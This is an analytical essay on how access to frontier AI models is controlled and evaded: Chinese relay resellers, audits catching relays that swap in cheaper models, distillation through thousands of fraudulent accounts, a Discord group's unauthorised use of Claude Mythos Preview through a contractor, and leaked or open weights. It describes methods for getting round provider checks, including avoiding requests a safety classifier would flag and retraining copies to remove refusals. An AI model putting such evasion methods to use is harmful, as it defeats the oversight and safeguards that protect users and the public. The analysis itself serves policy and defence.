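A large company can easily satisfy a rule about location by opening a subsidiary in Singapore and buying access there, so Anthropic's rule of September 2025 is based on ownership. It excludes any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a place Anthropic doesn't serve. If a Shenzhen electronics company owns all of a Dutch holding company, which owns 60% of a games studio in Singapore, the studio can't use Claude, even if it has no Chinese staff and keeps no data in China. The rule is less clear for a studio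 with a 40% Chinese shareholder. That stake is below the threshold, but the rule also covers companies whose ownership puts them under the "control" of an excluded country, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't define "control".

Anthropic argued that the law in countries like China can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where it operates or what its staff want. It also worried that such companies would use its models for distillation and compete with American companies. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called the rule the first public move by a major US AI company to exclude customers because of their foreign owners, and said it could affect revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars. A possible loss of that size suggests the rule is more than symbolic, although it also keeps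 Claude from some of Anthropic's competitors.

### What each check can establish

According to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, a customer needs a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a matching billing address to open a Claude account. In April 2026, Anthropic also began asking some users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie, usually because of their activity or because their account looked suspicious. It had not checked all users this way by June, when the Commerce Department's order suddenly made users' nationality matter.

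| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The country of the last server the connection came through | Where the person is, if she uses a VPN or a relay |
| Phone number | That somebody could receive a message on it | Who uses the account |
| Card and billing address | Where a bank issued the card | Whether the card is stolen, or whom the payer is buying for |
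| Ownership of a company | Who owns it on paper | Hidden owners, and outsiders who use its account |
| Photo ID and selfie | That somebody matching the document took part in the check | Who types the questions afterwards |
| Search for linked accounts | That many accounts behave like a single customer | Who that customer is, without other evidence |

Even a perfect ID check is of limited use here. A driving licence usually doesn't show the holder's nationality, and a passport doesn't show where the holder lives. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, says she uses Claude in mainland China through a VPN and has never had to show an ID. A stricter system might have caught her, but the first five checks in the table all examine the account holder, so they fail when an account holder in a permitted country sells access to someone who isn't in one.

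### Who sells relayed access, and why it is cheap

Chinese developers call a relay a transfer station, and its customers pay in yuan. Qian describes a trade in which some sellers acquire accounts in bulk, others run the relays, and resellers buy access wholesale and sell it on shopping sites. The buyers include students, professors, hobbyists, software companies and app makers. Few sellers do more than one or two of these jobs, so when Anthropic bans a relay's accounts, the relay can buy new ones from another seller.

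Resellers make little effort to hide. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that, according to an occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sell access to Claude. Relays are also technically illegal in China, because AI services there must register and pass a security assessment, but the authorities seldom pursue small ones.

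The best count comes from the security company Team Cymru, which confirmed 10,867 relay servers over eight days of scanning the internet and later found more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*). The servers were spread over 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11% of the first group, so Anthropic cannot deal with them by complaining to a single hosting company. The number of servers is a poor guide to the number of users, because one relay may serve thousands of customers while another may be a programmer's private set-up.

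Relays typically charge 70–90% less than Anthropic, partly because they get access cheaply. Some relays divide a flat monthly subscription, which costs far less than the same amount of use through the API, among several customers. Others exploit free credits and student discounts or use stolen credit cards, though nobody knows how much of the supply is stolen.

A relay can also save money by secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model. It can sell records of requests and answers too, which its operator can read because the relay has to decrypt them before passing them on. When a programmer uses Claude to repair an app, the record contains her company's code, the model's attempts and the version that worked, which is good material for training another model. Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit is in the records, but she couldn't verify that relays sell them systematically.

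A buyer may therefore be giving away her employer's code to save on its AI bill. She is also unlikely to get a refund. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 relays and found that individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the study was finished.

### Whether relays deliver the model they advertise

Zhang and colleagues found their 17 relays in the code behind 187 academic papers, most of them by researchers in places such as China where access is restricted. They tested three of the relays on eight models each, sending a fixed set of questions and using a program to match the answers to the known patterns of different models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. The program was correct 96% of the time on test cases where the researchers knew the right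 answer.

Not all of those 11 failures look like fraud. In four of them, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same company, an unlikely substitute for a relay trying to cheat its customers. In two others, the matching program may have been wrong when it matched a relay's GPT-5 to a small open-weight Chinese model. The relay's scores on a hard mathematics competition were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5's, which is much too good for a model of that size.

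The most worrying result was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed the identity test but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through the relays, compared with about 84% through Google's own API. A user who checked only the model's identity would have missed this drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays used the real model but saved money by cutting the amount of reasoning it did before answering. All three relays had nearly the same scores, so they may share a supplier.

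In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more recent audit, covering 20 relays that sell GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They chose questions that these models usually get right and cheaper ones usually get wrong, asked each question five times, and compared the relays' scores with those of the official APIs. Seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price gave significantly different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. The worst relay got 41% of its Claude Opus 5 answers right, while the official API got 100%.

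The gap is only weak evidence that more expensive relays are better. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy in their smaller sample. Relays also change over time. When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 relay–model pairs had moved into or out of the suspicious group.

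A relay that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests is hard to catch. In a simulation, Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of its cheaper relative GPT-6 Luna, and their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. A third audit, *KBF* (2026), judged seven of 28 models on six relay platforms inconsistent with the real ones. The true share could be higher, since audits can miss partial substitution.

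Five relays in Wu and colleagues' sample also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (fragments of text) than the official API counted for identical requests. At one of them, the researchers could confirm from the account balance that they had paid for the extra tokens. Four relays returned requests to run software tools when the researchers had forbidden it, which could be dangerous if a program obeys them automatically, but the researchers found no malicious code in 3,332 answers.

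These relays had English websites and accepted credit cards or PayPal, and the researchers tested them from the United States. The audit therefore left out many of the relays that Chinese customers use. The samples are too selective to estimate the market's fraud rate, but they are a good reason to distrust any research that used a relay. For example, a paper about how easily people can jailbreak GPT-5 may be about some other model, and neither its authors nor its readers would know.

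### Impostor sites during the Fable 5 shutdown

A relay has to deliver some model to keep its customers, while an impostor site only has to look convincing until a visitor enters a password or card number. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 was a good opportunity for impostor sites because people were searching for a product that was no longer available.

*Fable, Claude, and Mythos Ban* (2026), by the security company BforeAI, reports 117 web addresses using the names Fable, Claude or Mythos. People registered 61 of them between 15 and 21 June, the second week of the shutdown, up from 15 the week before. Some sounded like a replacement for Fable 5 or a version of it for programmers. About 20 combined "Fable" with words such as "crypto" and "token", and others advertised legal jobs connected with Claude.

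BforeAI's title calls all 117 domains malicious, which is an exaggeration. Several were insults aimed at Anthropic, one was a question about whether Fable was still banned, and some had no working site. More than two dozen dated from before June, so the shutdown can't explain them. BforeAI sells protection against impostor sites, so it has a reason to include doubtful cases. It doesn't report how many people lost money or passwords. The jump in the second week is still striking. A provider that has to switch off a popular model could reduce the danger by telling users at once that no official replacement exists.

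### 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts

Relays also serve much bigger customers than students and programmers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

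DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards to train its own model to give answers Claude would approve of. Moonshot also tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind Claude's answers, which is more useful for training than the answers alone.

Anthropic counted about 24,000 accounts and just over 16 million exchanges:

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 670 exchanges per account

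Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted. Over one month, 670 exchanges per account would be about 22 a day, and over three months about seven. A programmer working with Claude can easily send more than that in a morning. A cap of 300 exchanges per account would have annoyed many ordinary customers, and the developers could still have collected the same material with about 53,000 accounts. That number is realistic for this trade, because a single relay network was already running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

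The number of exchanges per account varied between companies. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 each. A limit on each account would have worked better against Moonshot than against the others, although businesses often send that many requests for legitimate reasons.

Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for connections between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. In other cases, many accounts sent variations of the same prompt about one narrow skill, tens of thousands of times. A single request to analyse data like an expert is harmless, and only the repetition shows that it is part of a campaign. The relays made these patterns harder to detect by mixing the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

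Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff. It also says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These details make Anthropic's claims fairly convincing, but it did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check who was behind the accounts. Team Cymru could see traffic between relays and Anthropic, but not its contents. In one group of relays, it found 58 times as much data going to Anthropic as coming back. Markovic reports that this could fit large-scale automated querying, but that the researchers couldn't confirm distillation. The imbalance could equally come from ordinary programming, since coding assistants send whole files to the model and often get back a few changed lines.

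### How much distillation explains

The US government took up the accusation in April, when a White House memo described "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones. China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

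The dates given in the advisory can't be right. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5, to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The public could use Fable 5 for just over three days in June and another 16 days in July before Moonshot unveiled K3. That is probably enough time to collect answers for the last stage of training, when a developer refines a model's skills. Moonshot must have built most of K3 before Fable 5 was on sale, so distilling Fable 5 can explain only part of K3's ability.

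Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026). American companies do use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but the complaint is about using fake accounts to distill somebody else's model. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

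Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. This is better evidence of widespread use than the advisory, because much of it comes from the Chinese organisations themselves. But it doesn't show how much worse their models would be without the American output. To find that out, somebody would have to train the same model with and without that output and publish the comparison.

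If distillation explains most of Chinese developers' progress, keeping them off American models would slow them down a lot, but if it is one factor among several, even a perfect exclusion would delay them less. Anthropic leans towards the first view and adds that distillation on this scale itself requires advanced chips, so the United States should keep restricting those as well. Anthropic competes with these developers and has long supported chip controls, so its position is unsurprising.

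### Who pays for stricter checks

Stricter checks make accounts scarcer and relays more expensive, which will put off some buyers. They also discourage companies that care about their reputation, since a firm that might ignore the terms of service will be more reluctant to present a false ID. A provider that knows who its customers are also has a better chance of tracing somebody who uses a model to plan an attack. This is harder when the person uses a relay, because many users share an account registered in another name.

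ID checks mostly reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Users ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and an ID check can tie those questions to a name and a face. Some lawful users have no suitable document, and others, such as journalists and dissidents, have good reason not to hand one over. In response to the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification in its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. These groups are also the least able to afford the full price.

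Relay operators can get past identity checks by paying other people to complete them. Qian writes that agents recruit people in poorer countries to do this in person, but the account comes partly from informal conversations, so it is hard to say how common the practice is. A similar trade had already developed when the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin required iris scans, and sellers offered scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. If someone sells the use of her face to verify a Claude account, a criminal may later use it to open a bank account.

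Replacing all 24,000 accounts at $30 each would cost $720,000, which a company training a frontier model can afford. A universal ID check would therefore be harder on ordinary users than on the companies Anthropic most wants to exclude. Checking people only when their accounts seem to be linked to many others is a better trade-off, and it is closer to what Anthropic does now.

Providers could also reduce demand for relays. Zhang and colleagues suggest cheaper or sponsored access for academics, and joint projects in which a colleague in a permitted country runs the queries. This would draw some honest customers away from the relays, where their ordinary traffic helps to hide distillers, though it would not stop MiniMax.

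The three security agencies recommend a harsher measure: subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. A distiller might then waste months on bad data. But a university group testing Claude also sends thousands of similar questions about one narrow skill. If Anthropic mistook the group for a distiller, the group would publish wrong results without learning why, whereas it could at least complain about a blocked account.

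## Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Relays need a steady supply of accounts because Anthropic keeps closing them. By contrast, a private online group seems to have needed only one person whose job made access possible to use Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to members of Project Glasswing. The unauthorised group gained access the same day and was still using the model two weeks later, when Bloomberg first reported the access.

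### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes its hacking skill to its programming skill. A model that can understand and change complicated software can also find the flaws in it. By the time of the announcement, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

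An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers were most worried that Mythos Preview could find flaws, write exploits for them and combine several exploits into a complete attack. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that engineers with no security training asked for working attacks in the evening and had them by morning.

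Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. Its announcement, which Willison (2026) quoted, warned that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". In June, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched on 7 April, according to a letter that 35 members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) sent to the national cyber director in May.

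Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, called all this "fear-based marketing", but independent tests mostly support Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The research organisation Epoch AI collected about fifteen hacking benchmarks for *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits.

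Anthropic also lacked a safe way to release the model. As late as 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that no developer, to the company's knowledge, had built safeguards strong enough for general release. Anthropic released Fable 5, with new safeguards, a week later.

### Who was allowed in

Glasswing began with eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic added more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic later put the total at roughly 50, though news reports often give it as 40. Partners were supposed to use the model for defensive work, through Anthropic's API or the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits towards their usage.

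There was no full public list of members. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA was not a member, which explains the title of Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*.

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and their employees use it. If a bank has 60 security engineers, the restriction depends on all 60 and on how the bank stores its API keys. It also depends on Anthropic's suppliers, who aren't counted as Glasswing members.

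### How the group got in

The detailed account comes from one unnamed person, who feared reprisals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that this person provided screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. These are good evidence that the group had access, but the rest of the account depends largely on the person's word.

According to the extract on Slashdot, the group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, and collected information about unreleased AI models. The person had done contract work for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models, and so already had permission to use some of them. The group guessed where Anthropic was hosting Mythos Preview from Anthropic's practices with earlier models. A data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with several AI developers, had revealed some of those practices.

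Guessing where a model is hosted isn't normally enough to use it, because the server also checks credentials, though several headlines made the guess sound like the whole method. A careful system checks both who the user is and whether that user may use the particular model. The contractor could pass the first check. If the system skipped the second, or the contractor's permission covered more models than the job required, Anthropic or its supplier had made an avoidable mistake. If the contractor was entitled to use Mythos Preview and let friends in, the breach would have been much harder to prevent. The need to guess suggests an avoidable mistake, since an authorised evaluator would presumably have known where the model was.

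Anthropic confirmed much less. AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a supplier's computer system. The company had found no sign that the problem went beyond that system or affected Anthropic's own systems. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic uses a small number of these suppliers to help develop its models. The reported access was therefore through a company working for Anthropic, and no Glasswing partner seems to have been at fault.

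Anthropic did not confirm the guess, the dates or the number of people involved. It also did not confirm the most worrying claim, that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models. If that is true, fixing the permissions for Mythos Preview alone would not have ended the group's unauthorised access.

### What the group did, and what Anthropic could take back

The person told Bloomberg that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. The group had avoided questions about hacking and built things like simple websites, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice.

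If so, this was a sensible way to hide, because a request for a website contains nothing for a safety classifier to flag. To catch the group, Anthropic would have had to check who was using the model, for example by looking for a supplier's account that had started using a model outside its assignment. Anthropic's statement referred to "a report", which suggests the company learned of the intrusion from journalists, though it may have known more than it said.

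The group had access to a hosted model but never held its weights. In their letter, the members of the U.S. House of Representatives described the incident as "not model-weight theft". Anthropic could therefore end the group's access by closing an account or changing a permission. According to Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, Anthropic later ended access for the South Korean telecommunications company that had worried officials, who then held off on export controls for a time.

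Closing an account doesn't remove the answers its user already has, though. If the group had asked for exploits, it could have kept them, and most of the flaws those exploits relied on would have stayed open for weeks. As far as anyone knows, the group did little harm, because of what its members chose to ask for.

It is unclear when the group lost access. In late April, VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had cut the group off, or whether it knew exactly how the group got in. There seems to be no later public account of what the investigation found.

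The published rules for Mythos models did change over the following months, but Anthropic has not linked the changes to the breach:

- In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access.
- On 6 October it moved Glasswing's members into the "Specialized Access" tier of a wider programme for security professionals, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).
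- It now keeps users' data for 30 days by default so that it can monitor safety, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes. That should make it easier to reconstruct what an intruder did.

These rules apply to customers and don't show whether Anthropic has closed the route through its suppliers, which the group reportedly used. The House members wanted the government's voluntary framework for early access to cover this route, including how suppliers' systems are secured and how a developer revokes access after misuse.

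### Whether a hostile government got in too

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could reach the model, "it's already been breached by China". Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) raises the same worry about Russia, North Korea and Iran. It also argues that either Mythos is dangerous and the lapse was colossal, or the lapse was unimportant and Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

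The evidence from outside testers favours the first half of the dilemma. The claim about China is much weaker. An intelligence service could try to recruit a contractor or break into a supplier, and it would be more patient than a group of enthusiasts. A second intrusion is therefore plausible, but the first is not evidence that it happened.

Nobody has publicly connected the White House's suspicion in June about a China-linked group to the April breach, and it is unclear exactly what the White House suspected. According to Nolan, it suspected that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon discovered. Anyone could buy Fable 5, so using that jailbreak would not have required a leak from Glasswing.

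### The arithmetic of shared access

Lindner also argued that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A simple calculation shows how far this argument goes. Let *n* be the number of people with access, and *p* the chance that any one of them lets an outsider in during a year, deliberately or by carelessness. The chance that one person doesn't is 1 − *p*. If people act independently, the chance that nobody does is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

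chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The two values of *p* below are hypothetical, because nobody knows the real one. The number of people is also a guess. It assumes 60 people at each member organisation, which gives 3,000 for the original 50 or so members and 12,000 after the June expansion.

| People with access | If *p* is 1 in 1,000 | If *p* is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
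| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 12,000 | More than 99.9% | 70% |

With the higher value, Lindner is right, and a leak within a year was close to certain. With the lower value, the original programme would probably have got through its first year without a leak. Whether a leak was "bound to happen" therefore depends on how careful people are as well as how many of them there are.

The breach came on the first day, which is also unlikely under this calculation. Even with 3,000 people and the higher value of *p*, the chance of a leak on any particular day is below 1%. A better explanation is that one person was far more likely than average to let others in. This person already had credentials and belonged to a group whose hobby was finding unreleased models. Removing that person's access would have reduced the risk more than removing the access of a thousand ordinary engineers.

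The other weak assumption is that leaks are independent. People at the same company share training, passwords and permission settings, so their mistakes tend to happen together. Suppose, as an extreme case, that either all 60 people at an organisation leak or none do. There are then only 50 separate chances of a leak instead of 3,000, and with the higher value of *p* the yearly risk falls from 95% to about 5%, but a single failure exposes all 60 people's access. The real situation is somewhere in between, and the formula leaves out the worst case, in which one wrong setting at Anthropic opens the model to every contractor, however careful the partners are.

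Anthropic's record in the weeks before the breach gives some reason to worry about such shared failures. Fortune had learned of Mythos from a publicly accessible database, and Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code.

Under the same formula, making each person ten times less likely to leak reduces the risk about as much as removing nine people out of ten, and it lets the defenders who need the model keep it. Separate permissions for each model, individual logins, and alerts when an account does something outside its owner's job would all help. Lindner advised companies to limit who can reach their most important systems. This is sound advice for suppliers, who may not need the newest model, but applying it to the partners would conflict with Glasswing's purpose. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need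 such tools.

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A public release on 7 April would have given criminals the same tool before most of those flaws were fixed. Although a leak was likely from the start, and a few people who wanted to build websites did get in, the restriction was still worth having if it kept most attackers out for those two months.

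## Copied weights: Llama, DeepSeek and the limits of recall

Anthropic could cut off the intruders who used Mythos Preview because they never held its weights. A developer can't cut off somebody who has copied the weights, because the copy runs on that person's own or rented machines. The copy also lacks the provider's safety classifiers. It keeps any refusal behavior the developer trained into the weights, but whoever holds the copy can remove that with further training.

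### How Llama got out

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The largest had 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. Google and OpenAI let outsiders use their newest models only through a chatbot or an API, whereas Meta gave the model files to researchers it approved case by case.

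A week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that it "quickly proliferated across the internet". The link was for BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders also pass pieces of a file to others, so there is no central server to shut down. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes a user who had the smallest model running by 4 March. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta didn't deny the leak, and it defended sharing its models with researchers.

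Meta then tried copyright law. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl, which it said hosted the model or helped people download it. Other users had made hundreds of copies of the repository. Meta's agent checked a sample and believed that most of the copies also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories. The takedown affected only GitHub, and people had already been sharing the files over BitTorrent for more than two weeks.

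U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in June. They argued that Meta should have expected its Llama model to spread, and complained that it would write a message pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted them, and whether it had considered giving them access through an API instead.

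An API would have let Meta close the account of anyone who broke the rules. But the senators acknowledged that some kinds of research and testing are harder with a closed system than with the full model. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment, but Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science.

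In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed most companies to use it commercially. A year later it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Meta evidently valued wide distribution more than control. The 2023 LLaMA leak is good evidence of how fast weights spread, but poor evidence of the damage a leak could do today, because LLaMA was a weak model by current standards.

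### DeepSeek R1 without DeepSeek

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them. Microsoft began offering R1 on its Azure cloud on 29 January, the day DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores. Amazon followed on 30 January, the day Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

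An Italian company could therefore lose access to DeepSeek's app and get the same model from an American supplier in the same week. This didn't defeat the order's purpose, because the authority was worried about what DeepSeek did with personal data, and when Microsoft runs R1, users' questions go to Microsoft's machines. But a government that considered the model itself dangerous would have achieved very little by removing the app.

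Other companies also changed the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to answer questions on subjects that China censors. If a regulator had persuaded DeepSeek to correct a fault in R1, Perplexity, Microsoft and everyone else with a copy could have ignored the correction. Because other companies can run and change R1 without DeepSeek, it is also hard for US agencies to tell which products their order against DeepSeek covers.

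### The memory a copy needs

A copy is useful only to someone with a computer that can run it. The main obstacle is memory, because a graphics chip works quickly only with weights that are in its own memory. Modular's *Calculating GPU memory for serving LLMs* explains that the amount depends mainly on the number of parameters and the precision with which the computer stores each one:

memory for the weights ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

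A byte is eight bits. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion parameters, so at 16 bits (two bytes) each, its weights take up 16 GB. People often compress weights to 4 bits by rounding the numbers, which makes the model somewhat less accurate:

8 billion × 0.5 bytes = 4 GB

The computer also needs memory for the conversation and for the software that runs the model. APXML's *Llama 3.1 8B* puts the total at about 7 GB for a conversation of moderate length, which fits on a 12 GB home graphics card.

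Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much larger open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At 4 bits each, the same calculation gives:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 GB

The real figure is probably a little higher. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with the same number of parameters, and the cloud company Spheron says K3's files total 1,561 GB. The 4-bit format adds a scaling factor for each small group of numbers, and K3 presumably stores some parts more precisely. If K3.1 Pro used 8 bits throughout, it would need about 2,800 GB.

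Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a design that reduces calculation but not memory use. The model contains 896 "experts", or blocks of weights, and uses only 16 of them for each fragment of text. About 104 billion parameters are active at a time, less than 4% of the total. But the next fragment may need different experts, so all 896 have to stay in memory.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can run it |
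|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, smallest | 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB | A home graphics card |
| LLaMA, smallest leaked model | 7 billion | 16 | 14 GB | A top home graphics card |
| LLaMA, largest leaked model | 65 billion | 16 | 130 GB | Two data-centre chips with 80 GB each |
| Llama 3.1, largest | 405 billion | 8 | 405 GB | One server with eight such chips |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 8 | 671 GB | Slightly more than one such server |
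| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | About 4 | 1,561 GB | Eight of Nvidia's newest data-centre chips, or 32 older ones |

A private person can therefore run a small Llama model at home but can't run a model the size of Kimi K3 at a useful speed. Immersive Labs' *Fable 5 is back* (2026) argued that banning a hosted model achieves little when capable open-weight models are "already on many people's laptops". Small models are, but the open models closest to Fable 5 don't fit on a laptop. Even *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a third-party copy compressed to about 2.5 bits per parameter, would take up around 875 GB.

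But people can rent the hardware instead of owning a data centre. The official instructions in vLLM's *Kimi K3* call for at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips. In July 2026 the cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on 32 older H100 chips instead, at $64 an hour, and it was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. A weekend would cost about $3,000, which is too much for most hobbyists, but a criminal gang could easily afford it.

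Storing a copy is cheaper still. K3's files fit on a two-terabyte drive, so someone who can't run the model today can keep it until the hardware gets cheaper. Even if a government stopped every company from hosting K3, someone with a saved copy could put up a new mirror years later.

### Takedown notices, hosting sites and licences

Takedown notices work best against unauthorised copies. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* advises copyright owners to check their licences before complaining, in case they have already authorised the copy. DeepSeek has authorised every copy of R1, so it would have no grounds to complain even if it changed its mind. A government that wanted R1 removed couldn't use this procedure either, because only the copyright owner or its agent can send a notice.

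It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all. American copyright law protects works by human authors, and a computer calculates the weights during training. A developer could argue that its engineers chose the data and the design. It would be awkward for Meta to argue in court that copyright protects weights, because the company had used copyright to protect Llama while arguing against it for everyone else, according to a Business Insider report summarised in Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*.

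A law could require hosting sites to remove dangerous models, whoever owns the copyright. Very large models are expensive to store, so most people get them from a few big sites such as Hugging Face. Removal from those sites would stop casual users and companies that want a reliable supplier. But ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site, already has a version of K3 for Huawei's chips, and American officials couldn't order the site to take it down. Sites covered by the law would also have to recognise altered copies. A simple check compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of banned files, but compressing or retraining a model changes its fingerprint.

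Licences let a developer set conditions after publication, at least for people who obey them. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that the Heretic project removed its modified Llama models from every repository it controlled after Meta sent it a legal notice. Anyone who had already downloaded the models presumably still has them. Licences work much better against companies with customers and legal departments than against anonymous users, who are also the most likely to want a model for crime. Under EU law, asking people to delete their copies might count as a recall, although any copies they kept would still work.

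### Limits on computing power

The largest models need data-centre chips, so a government could try to control the chips instead of the weights. Cloud companies know who pays them and can shut down a customer's machines. This restores some of the control a developer loses when it publishes weights.

Running one copy of a model takes very little hardware by industry standards. Developers train frontier models on many thousands of chips, and a limit on rentals of that size would affect few customers. A limit low enough to catch someone renting 32 chips would also cover many universities and start-ups. The cloud company would then have to find out which model each of them was running, which most customers would consider private.

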